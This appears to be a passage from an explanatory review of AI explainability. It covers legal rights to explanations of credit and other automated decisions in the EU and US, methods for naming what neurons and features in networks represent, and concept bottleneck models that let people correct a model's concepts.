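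The AI Act partly fills this gap. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use, including systems for employment, education, law enforcement and assessing creditworthiness. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand an explanation from the organisation that used a listed system (the deployer) if it based a decision on the system's output. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

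The deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This mostly requires explaining the decision, so an organisation could apparently comply by saying who decided, what the system contributed and what else counted, without describing how the model reached its output. If the deployer simply followed the output, it is less clear whether the main elements include the reasons for that output. The preamble, in Springlex's unofficial copy of the Act, supports a demanding reading, since the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC (2026), which represents European consumer organisations, likewise argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

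Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. That seems right for fully automated decisions, but where a person has the final say, Article 86 may be the only one of the two rights that an applicant can use.

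Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are meant for people who work with a system rather than those it affects. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the output, but only "where applicable". Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard it when necessary, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. Neither article gives a loan applicant any rights, though she may benefit if the loan officer understands the system better.

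### When the AI Act's duties begin

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the application of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws.

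The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, or change the article's wording. Formally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had earlier given that date in a consumer manual.

Probably no one can use it yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant could reply that Annex III lists credit assessment whether or not the classification rules apply yet.

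She would still face Article 111(2). As amended, it covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules started to apply. The Act applies to operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. The only general exception is for practices that the Act prohibits outright. Read literally, this exempts the operators of every Annex III system now in use from Article 86, and a bank that keeps an old credit model without significantly changing its design could remain exempt after December 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

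### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people a right to the specific reasons why a lender refused them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender cannot simply say that an applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision.

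In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, stated in a circular that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even if they use complex algorithms. On this view, a lender is not excused because its model is too opaque for it to identify the reasons. Such guidance interprets the Act and the regulation without adding to them, so the basic duty would remain even if the bureau withdrew the circular.

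### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to score loan applications based on income, debts, length of employment and thirty other facts, and the bank rejects a woman's application. It considers sending her a list of weights or a saliency map, which here would be a copy of her application form with the most important entries shaded darkest.

If the bank is in the EU and no person was involved, she can demand an explanation under the GDPR. The saliency map would help her see which data mattered, but not whether her debts counted for or against her, or by how much they would have to change. By itself it would probably not explain the procedure the bank applied. A list of the network's weights would explain even less, since it would be no more intelligible to her than the formula in CK's case. With a logistic regression, a short list of weights could come close to an adequate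 explanation if the bank also explained in plain words how each one affected her score. Following the CJEU's suggestion, the bank could tell her something like "with debts of €9,000 instead of €14,000, we would have approved the loan".

If an officer made the decision using the score as one consideration, the woman would have to rely on Article 86, assuming it already applies to the bank's system. Neither the map nor the weights would show what role the score played. The bank would have to tell her, for example, that the officer saw a low score, checked her payslips and refused the loan because her debts were high and her job was new.

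An American bank would have to send her reasons such as "debts too high for your income", so the map and the weights would both be inadequate as notices. The bank might still use them to choose the reasons. For scoring systems that award points for each factor, the commentary on Regulation B suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short:

shortfall = average points for the factor − her points

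The bank may use the average for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Say she has 12 points for debts and 10 for length of employment. If applicants who just passed averaged 20 and 14, her shortfalls are 8 and 4, and debts are the main reason. If all applicants averaged 15 and 17, her shortfalls are 3 and 7, and the main reason is her short employment. The commentary allows either method. A neural network does not produce separate points for debts and employment, so the bank would first need a post-hoc method to estimate what each contributed. The notice would be no more accurate than that estimate.

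### Whether the explanation must be faithful

None of these laws defines how faithful an explanation must be to the model or how to measure this, though some clearly require the explanation to be true. Under the GDPR, the company must explain the procedure it "actually applied", and under the commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must be accurate. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations but does not mention accuracy.

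CK's case shows how hard it can be for the person affected to find out that an explanation is wrong. The Vienna court became suspicious because the company's information indicated good credit, but CK had been refused. The CJEU held that the company must explain this difference. An explanation that fit the refusal but gave the wrong reason for it would not have raised this suspicion. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. The CJEU's answer does not grant her that, but it allows a court or authority to examine what the company wants to keep secret.

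An expert could use a scoring formula to recalculate CK's score and compare it with other people's. If the bank uses a neural network, the expert could change the fact that the bank cites and run the network again. If lowering the woman's debts never improves her score, the bank's explanation is probably false. If it does improve her score, her debts mattered, but something the bank left out may have mattered more.

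## How people and algorithms name what a network has learned

An expert can change a loan applicant's debts and rerun the network to see whether the score changes, but this doesn't show what the network computes from the debts before it produces the score. To find that out, researchers examine the hidden neurons and try to describe in words what activates them. Software can record a neuron's activation for thousands of inputs, but this produces only numbers. People supply the descriptions, either directly or through material they made earlier, such as labelled photographs, an encyclopaedia or a language model's training text.

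### Starting from concepts people already have

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label neurons by comparing their activations with pictures that people have labelled. They combined five earlier collections in which people had marked scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials and textures, often down to the individual pixel, and used software to label the colours. The combined set has more than a thousand concepts, each with an English word, and a pixel can belong to several of them. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.

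The rest of the procedure is automatic. A hidden neuron in an image network usually processes one small region after another, so it produces a grid of activations for each picture. The software runs every picture through the network and finds the level that only the highest 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed. It then enlarges each grid to the size of its picture, marks the area above that level, and compares this active area with the pixels that people labelled with a concept, such as "lamp":

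overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of the areas

Both pixel counts are totals over all pictures with labels of the relevant kind. If the overlap exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a lamp detector. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label with the highest overlap.

This threshold is low. When a neuron's active area is the same size as the area labelled "lamp", only about 8% of each needs to overlap. The fixed level of 0.5% also makes it harder for a neuron to count as a detector of a common concept. A neuron that responded only to one colour covering a fifth of all pixels would score at most 0.005 ÷ 0.2 = 0.025, too low to count. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare whole networks, and the networks' ranking stayed the same when they changed the overlap threshold. The choice of threshold is a greater concern for anyone who relies on the label of a single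 neuron.

Paid online raters also checked the labels. For each neuron, they saw 15 pictures with its most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. The network had learned to recognise places, and the test covered only neurons for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last of the five layers tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early layers respond to simple patterns, and the collection has few words for these.

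If a neuron responds to something that the collection doesn't include, the method either gives it no label or uses the closest available one. It labeled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". If most of the strongly lined areas in the collection are crosswalks, the overlap score can't show which description is better. The difference would matter for an image of a window blind, which has horizontal lines but no crosswalk.

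The method also assumes that a single neuron is the right thing to name. To test this, Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 neurons and mixed their activations by a random rotation, so that each new activation was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rest of the network can reverse such a rotation, so the outputs need not change. But the number of distinct concepts that matched an individual activation fell by 80%, which suggests that training had lined up some concepts with individual neurons. Two networks can therefore give identical answers even if one has far fewer neurons that anyone can name.

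A concept can also matter to a network without having a neuron of its own. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore look at the activations of a whole layer. With their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a person can test whether a particular concept matters to the network, such as whether stripes matter when it recognises zebras. The person collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30 from a search engine, and random pictures for contrast.

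Software runs both sets through the network and records the layer's activations. It then trains a linear classifier, which separates the two sets with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures. For each zebra photograph x, the software calculates how the network's "zebra" output would change if the layer's activations moved very slightly in that direction:

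S(x) = [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] ÷ ε, as ε approaches zero

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, and h is the part of the network from that layer to the "zebra" output. S(x) is a directional derivative. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive, so if a small step towards "striped" raises the output for 90 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.9. The score does not measure how much the output rises, so a concept that raises it slightly for every photograph scores higher than one that raises it a great deal for half of them.

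A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. To rule out meaningless results, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5, the score of a concept that lowers the output as often as it raises it. In one layer, this test rejected "dotted" for zebra photographs despite its high score. The concepts that passed included "striped" for zebras and "red" for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network they examined had been given gender as a category.

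A concept can pass the test against random pictures even if the person has given it the wrong name. Kim and colleagues defined "CEO" with a set of photographs, then sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to that concept. The top three were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits and ties. A set of photographs always shows more than the word the person has in mind, so a vector named "CEO" may stand for business clothes and still be stable over 500 runs. Sorting new pictures this way can expose the problem if someone looks at them. It also helps to replace the random pictures with closely related ones, for instance by contrasting stripes with dots and meshes.

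An expert can use TCAV to find where a network departs from her own reasoning. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. One type of aneurysm had a relatively high score for level 1, although doctors associate it with a higher level. This fitted the network's frequent mistake of grading level 1 as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. She could find the problem only because someone had thought to test for aneurysms. A method that tests only the concepts people choose would not have alerted the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s to chest pain, which they had not thought of.

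### Starting from what the network responds to

People may notice concepts that nobody had listed if they look at the network's responses before choosing any words. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) built an interface for this and tried it on photographs of 12 bird species.

The network they studied has 4,096 features in the relevant layer, far too many for a person to look through. An algorithm therefore trains a small additional network for each species, which condenses the 4,096 features into five and uses them to reproduce the original network's score for that species:

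score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

With the small networks in place, accuracy was the same for 11 of the 12 species and slightly higher for the other. For each photograph, the software keeps the smallest set of features that supplies at least 90% of the positive part of the score. If the positive terms are 6, 3.5 and 0.5, for example, it keeps the first two. It then produces a heat map for each of these features to show which region of the photograph activated it.

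An annotator looks at all the heat maps for one species, groups those that seem to belong together, and names each group. Annotators may merge groups, move maps between them, or leave a map unnamed. The explanation of the network's decision about a photograph is the list of names given to that photograph's maps. According to one annotator's names, for example, the network classified 57% of the Laysan albatross photographs by "eye" and "close wing".

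For most species, the five annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, and they tended to leave out the same ones. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear part of the background. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues treat such maps as possible warnings about the network, which is a good reason not to make people name everything. However, this left most annotators with a name for every map in fewer than half of the photographs.

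The software compared annotators by pairing their groups. When it matched each group with at most one other, an average of 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. People agreed less about names. Weighted by the number of maps, only 57% of matched groups had names that meant the same thing, even though Hamidi-Haines and colleagues counted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. The figure rose to 98% when they also accepted pairs in which one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". Two people may therefore see the same pattern in a network but describe it differently. In one case, one annotator's "eye" group corresponded partly to another's "head and wing".

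A condensed feature also didn't always get the same name. On average, only about half of a feature's named heat maps had its most common name. A name such as "eye" describes only where a heat map is brightest. The annotator has to guess from the photographs whether the network responded to the eye's colour, its shape or a ring of feathers around it, and a short name doesn't record that guess.

Sorting a large collection of maps by hand takes too long. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reduces the work with active learning, in which a person labels a few examples, a model learns from them, and the model's predictions help the person choose what to label next. The paper's system, ConceptExtract, cuts each photograph into patches and runs them through the network. It displays patches with similar activations close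 together and can mark those from misclassified photographs.

In one example, a user examines the ten classes on which the image network ResNet-101 does worst. She notices that patches with orange and black stripes often come from misclassified photographs. She marks four or five patches with these stripes and the same number without. The system makes extra training examples by flipping, rotating and blurring these patches, and trains a small network in about 50 seconds. The small network gives every patch a score between 0 and 1 for how confident it is that the patch shows the stripes. The user looks for patches that it has confidently scored wrong, labels them correctly and starts another round of training. She stops when nearly all the patches above 0.75 have stripes and those below 0.5 have none.

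The system can then calculate TCAV scores for the new concept. Stripes were important for tigers, tiger cats and tabby cats, three classes that the network often confused with one another. A human face was important for recognising a tench, a fish. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this comes from the training data, where many photographs show a person holding a tench.

The user decides where to look, what counts as a concept and when the small network has learned it. The display can influence where she looks. Marking misclassified photographs helps her find the causes of errors, but it would not draw her attention to a shortcut such as the angler's face, which usually leads to the right answer. She can also stop too early, because the patches she checks at the top and bottom of the scale are the easy cases. If she never looks at those in the middle, she may not notice that the system has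 learned "orange" instead of "orange and black stripes".

### Following one neuron from activation to label

All of these methods depend on someone choosing concepts or sorting pictures for the network being studied. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, want to avoid both hand-picked concepts and explanations written by a second opaque model. They use concept induction, a method from formal logic. A program called a reasoner takes two sets of examples and some background knowledge, then searches for a description that fits everything in one set and nothing in the other.

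Dalal and colleagues trained several image networks to tell ten kinds of scene apart, including bathrooms, kitchens, highways and streets. The pictures came from ADE20K, a public collection in which people have listed the objects in each picture. The best network, a ResNet50V2, classified 86.5% of the validation pictures correctly. The researchers tried to separately label each of the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. They chose this layer because late layers tend to respond to things like roads and faces, while early ones respond to lines and colours.

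For neuron 1, for example, the software runs 1,370 pictures through the network and finds the neuron's highest activation. Pictures that produce at least 80% of that activation become positive examples, those that produce at most 20% become negative examples, and the software ignores the rest.

The next step connects the pictures to the background knowledge, a hierarchy of about two million classes that researchers derived from Wikipedia's categories. If people have listed a door among the objects in a picture, the software looks for a class with exactly the same name and records that the picture contains an instance of it. These lists serve only to describe the pictures to the reasoner, and the network never received them during training.

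Ideally, the reasoner would find a description E that follows from the background knowledge K for every positive picture p and for no negative picture n:

K ⊨ E(p) for all p, and K ⊭ E(n) for all n

Often no description is perfect, so the reasoner ranks approximate ones by their coverage:

coverage(E) = (positive pictures that fit E + negative pictures that do not fit E) ÷ all pictures in the two sets

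For neuron 1 the best description was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. The third best was "bushes, bush", with 0.993.

A poor label can have very high coverage, because negative pictures may greatly outnumber positive ones. With 20 positive pictures and 980 negative ones, a description that fitted no picture would have a coverage of 0.98. The label for neuron 60, "paper_towels, jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but when Dalal and colleagues first tested it with 87 new pictures, none of them activated the neuron.

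The method depends on testing each label with new pictures. The team confirms a label if at least 80% of its test pictures activate the neuron. For neuron 1, they searched Google Images for "cross_walk" and collected 233 pictures. They tested the label on 186 of these, and 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, so the label was confirmed. Of the 47 pictures they had held back, 43 activated it. The median activation was 4.13 for these 47 pictures and zero for pictures found with other labels. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares how the two groups rank by activation, showed that a difference this large was very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001).

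The label "cross_walk" may be too narrow, since about 29% of the pictures found with other labels also activated the neuron. In the team's examples, many of these pictures showed other parts of roads, and several showed bushes or plants. Most of the example crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign.

Dalal and colleagues also gave the lists of objects to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and asked what distinguished the positive pictures from the negative ones. GPT-4's label for neuron 1 was "Street Scene". When they tested this label in the same way, 92.1% of its pictures activated the neuron, compared with 29.9% of the others. Both labels passed with almost the same figures, so the test cannot show whether the neuron responds to crosswalks or to streets in general. A better test would use pictures of streets without crosswalks,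 but someone would have to think of collecting them.

No picture activated 14 of the layer's neurons, and the reasoner's labels passed the 80% rule for 20 of the other 50. Only one of those 20, "building", then failed the Mann-Whitney test. GPT-4's labels passed the rule for 27 neurons, but many were duplicates, such as "Living Room", and only 14 were distinct, compared with 19 for the reasoner. Dalal and colleagues count the reasoner's greater variety as an advantage, which is reasonable if the aim is to tell neurons apart. GPT-4 did better if the aim is to find a confirmed label for as many neurons as possible.

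The 80% rule does not measure how often a neuron responds to pictures outside its label. Neuron 43 has the confirmed label "central_reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway. Pictures for that label activated it 95.5% of the time, but other pictures did so 85.0% of the time. A person who concluded from neuron 43's activation that a picture contained a central reservation would often be wrong. *ConceptLens* (Dalal and Hitzler, 2024) presents a tool that shows, beside each label, how often the neuron also responds to other things.

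Almost all of this can run without human help once people have chosen the background knowledge, listed the objects in the pictures and set the thresholds. If the annotators never mentioned shadows, no neuron can get the label "shadow". Dalal and colleagues call the 80% threshold for confirming a label somewhat arbitrary. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which tried looser thresholds and kept concepts from the 50 best descriptions. For one neuron this gave 15 concepts, including "arm", "ceiling", "lamp" and "windowpane". A person might have summed them up as a furnished room, but the reasoner's list contained no such phrase.

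The choice of words also affects the search for test pictures. In the earlier version, "edifice" brought up pictures of a watch with that name, and "base" brought up everything from bed frames to military bases. The team removed duplicates by hand but otherwise kept whatever the search returned, so a correct label could fail the test. In the 2024 version, "edifice" is part of the label "edifice, skyscraper", and the team searched for both words together, which probably kept out most of the watches.

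### Labels written by language models

In a language model, hidden neurons respond to words in context, and there are too many of them for people to describe one by one. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The Decoder, in *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, divides the method into three steps:

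1. GPT-4 receives passages of text together with the neuron's activations, and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word, or part of a word, in a passage.
3. Software compares these predictions with the real activations and calculates a score.

If the description is "names of Canadian cities" and the passage is "The mayor of Toronto plays hockey", GPT-4 would predict a high activation at "Toronto" and almost none elsewhere. If the neuron also responds to "hockey", the prediction is wrong at that word and the score falls. A label that is too narrow therefore scores lower with this method, though it can still pass the 80% rule of concept induction.

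OpenAI published a description and a score for every neuron in GPT-2, and its announcement calls the descriptions imperfect. Most of them scored poorly, according to the part of OpenAI's text that AI Singapore republished in 2024, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. The researchers found that they could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description based on how the neuron responded to them, by using a more capable model to write the descriptions, or by training the network under study with a different activation function. The last method helps only people who are free to train a new network.

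The low scores are from 2023, and scores rose with the capability of the model that wrote the descriptions, so newer models would probably do better. In the Breakout experiment by Goworek and colleagues, newer language models could read a whole network, though that network was written by Astra rather than trained.

People influence OpenAI's method mostly through its set-up. They choose which passages to give GPT-4, and if these are mainly passages that activate the neuron strongly, the description may leave out whatever activates it weakly. They also decide how high a score must be before they trust a description. The score measures how well GPT-4 can predict activations from the description, but a person may understand the same words differently. A doctor who reads "terms for severe illness" might expect the neuron to respond to "sepsis" but not to "terrible headache", while GPT-4 might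 predict a response to both. To find out whether a description is useful to doctors, researchers would have to ask doctors to make the predictions.

### Naming the steps between a question and an answer

Even a complete list of accurate labels would not explain a network's answer, because it would not show how the neurons affect one another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that tries to show this for one prompt at a time. According to Anthropic's blog post on the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one aim is to better understand what language models can do.

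The researchers use software that draws an attribution graph. Its points include the words of the prompt and the features that are active while the model processes them. A feature here is a pattern of activity across many neurons. An algorithm extracts these patterns because they are often easier to describe than single neurons. Lines between the points show how much each one influences the others and, ultimately, the next word of the answer. The graph also contains error terms for the parts of the computation that the features do not capture.

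A raw graph is too complicated for most people to follow. According to a reader's review of Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers often group features that play similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. For example, they might combine several features related to Texas into a single point. They treat the resulting, much simpler graph as a hypothesis about how the model arrived at its answer.

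Researchers test the hypothesis by intervening in the model. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph might show a "Texas" group influencing the answer "Austin". The researchers can suppress this group and see whether "Austin" becomes less likely. They can also replace it with a group for California, which should change the answer to "Sacramento" if the graph is right.

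Intervening on a named group of features is a stronger test than showing a network new pictures of crosswalks, because it checks whether the group affects the output. Pictures can only show what activates a neuron, and the rest of the network may make little use of that neuron. But a successful intervention doesn't fully justify the name. If the "Texas" group also contained features for cowboys or the American South, suppressing it might still remove "Austin" from the answer. The researchers also choose which prompts to study, which features to combine and which to leave out of the simplified graph. They could keep rearranging the groups until the graph seemed to make sense, so their predictions are most convincing when made before the intervention.

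Software can do some of the grouping. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes manual analysis as the bottleneck in interpreting attribution graphs and proposes a procedure that needs little supervision. The procedure measures how features respond to prompts in which a chosen concept varies, then groups the features that behave alike. In a test on two graphs for questions about capitals, these groups did better on measures of interpretability than groups based on geometric similarity. The test was small, and the relevant concepts in such questions are obvious. For a medical question, someone would first have to decide which concepts the prompts should vary, and a feature for a concept nobody had thought of could end up in the wrong group.

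## How people correct a network through its explanations

After seeing TCAV's explanation, an eye doctor wanted the network to give less weight to one type of aneurysm, but TCAV gave her no way to make that change. Other methods let a person respond to an explanation with a correction. Some use the correction to change one answer without changing the network, while others retrain the network with it, which can affect all its later answers.

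### Predicting concepts before the answer

A concept bottleneck model divides a network into two steps, so that people can correct what passes between them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the steps as two functions. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an X-ray of a knee, and predicts values for concepts that people have chosen in advance. The second, f, predicts the answer from those values alone:

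concepts: ĉ = g(x)

answer: ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Suppose that f grades arthritis from 0 to 3 with a weighted sum:

grade = 1 × narrowed joint + 1.5 × bone spur + 0.5 × calcification

For one X-ray, g predicts 0.8 for a narrowed joint, 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.1 for calcification. The weighted sum is 2.2, so the model gives grade 2. A radiologist sees that the spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The sum falls to 0.85 and the grade to 1. This intervention changes neither the image nor the model's weights, so the model will treat the next patient's X-ray as it would have before.

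The same change also explains the model's behavior, though not knees themselves, since she now knows that the model would have given grade 1 without the spur.

To train such a model, engineers need examples labelled with concepts as well as answers. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts assessed by radiologists, and 11,788 photographs of birds with 112 attributes such as wing colour. They trained g and f in three ways. In the first, f learned from the true concept values, independently of g. In the second, f learned from the values that g predicted. In the third, both learned together by minimising

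error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The bottleneck did reduce accuracy on birds. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of them, the jointly trained model 19.9% and the independently trained one 24.0%.

The team then simulated corrections by having software replace predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, because its f had learned from true values. But a joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its f had learned from g's outputs, which no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after.

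Corrections also helped the model identify bird species, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge that those results are optimistic. They had given all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a correction gave the model the attributes typical of the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looked different. The simulated experts also never made mistakes.

### Information that the concept names do not state

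A concept value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. The team's model had to decide whether a digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The team had removed every four and five, and half of the remaining pictures showed odd digits. The true concept values were therefore always "no", and a model that used them could only guess, but the team's model was right 69% of the time.

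This happened even though g had learned the concepts before anyone trained f to tell odd from even. The outputs of g are probabilities that depend on how much a picture looks like a four or a five. A handwritten 9 may look slightly more like a four than an 8 does, and f can use such differences. A person who read the explanation would see that the digit was almost certainly neither a four nor a five, but would not know why the model called it odd.

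*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

leakage = accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts

If the difference is negative, the leakage counts as zero. In the digit example, the leakage is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The best possible accuracy is obvious in that example because the concepts are useless, but a hospital would have to estimate it. High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

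Leakage tends to be worse when the list of concepts leaves out something important. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated concepts were present, but the model had values for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts alone would allow an AUC of 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because its two values also carried information about the third concept. The team tried adding an unnamed value to hold the missing information, but it did not reliably capture the third concept and sometimes contained information about the other two.

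An apparently simple remedy is to round every value to yes or no before f receives it. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model that does this, and learns its concepts separately from the task, by definition cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues are more doubtful, because they found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Rounding removes the small differences between probabilities, but a set of yes-or-no answers can still help identify the picture, whatever the concepts are called.

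*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless information about scales reaches f some other way. Since real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, strict bottlenecks would often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, some leakage is harmless as long as answers improve when people correct the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes encouraging such improvement by training the model to answer well when all its concepts have their true values.

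This is a reasonable test of whether a model uses its concepts, but a busy radiologist will correct only the values she notices. In the arthritis example, suppose a patient has a narrowed joint but no spur or calcification, so the right grade is 1, and g predicts 0.2 for narrowing, 0.6 for a spur and 0 for calcification. The sum is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the model gives the right grade because its two mistakes nearly cancel out. If the radiologist correctly removes the spur but overlooks the narrowing, the sum falls to 0.2 and the model gives the wrong grade, 0.

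That can happen without leakage, but leakage adds to the danger. Changing a named concept doesn't change the information that leaked elsewhere in the model, so f then receives combinations of values that may never have occurred in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied this in models with a side channel, a set of unnamed values that pass from g to f alongside the concepts. They proved that corrections can do any amount of harm even if the side channel contains almost all the missing information and each concept's information stays in its own value. Those conditions restrict where the information is, but not how f's output changes when someone changes part of it.

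In their experiments on bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 different lists of 50 attributes, trained models on each, and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. Models trained as Espinosa Zarlenga suggests did slightly better on average once all 50 attributes were correct. On the way there, however, 91.2% of the orders passed through a stage at which the model did worse than with no corrections at all. The team then added a penalty during training:

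penalty = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

Only harmful corrections add to the penalty. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, with almost no change in the models' accuracy of about 78%. The shares overstate the problem because they count any increase in error, however slight. The worst increase was already small on average, and it fell by 92.6%. But these figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction that is safe by this measure could still worsen the answer for a particular bird or patient.

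### What happened when people made the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated experts with people. In their first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs that showed either malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts and then a diagnosis, which was right for 70% of these photographs. Participants could change any concept with a slider and watch the diagnosis update. Half of them also saw saliency maps.

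The participants were right 78.3% of the time, more often than the model. Since nobody worked without the model, the study can't show whether it helped them. Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders and made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Accuracy was 78.6% for those who used the sliders and 78.0% for those who did not, a negligible difference in such a small group.

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played 15 games of blackjack, the first without any help. In the other 14, a model recognised the cards, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide. Half the participants had an accurate model, which recommended the correct move for 98.9% of its test pictures. The other half had a model that was correct for only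 81.3%, because the team had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. For each model, one group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw the concepts, a third had sliders as well, and a fourth had both sliders and saliency maps.

Seeing the concepts seemed to help. With the accurate model, players chose the right move 84.6% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 91.0% when they also saw the concepts. With the inaccurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Furby and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 for the improvement, but they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether concepts help. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

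Furby and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in joint accuracy between people who used sliders to make corrections and people who had no sliders (p = 0.27) or had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195). Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders chose to use them. Because they chose for themselves, even a clear difference might have come from their skill or interest in the task.

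People working with a model also did not clearly do better than the model alone. The best group using the accurate model reached 91.0%, compared with 98.9% for the model itself, and players who saw the inaccurate model's concepts did about as well as that model. The comparison is rough because the models were scored on test pictures, not on the hands people played. Still, anyone who only wanted correct blackjack moves would have done better to follow the accurate model every time.

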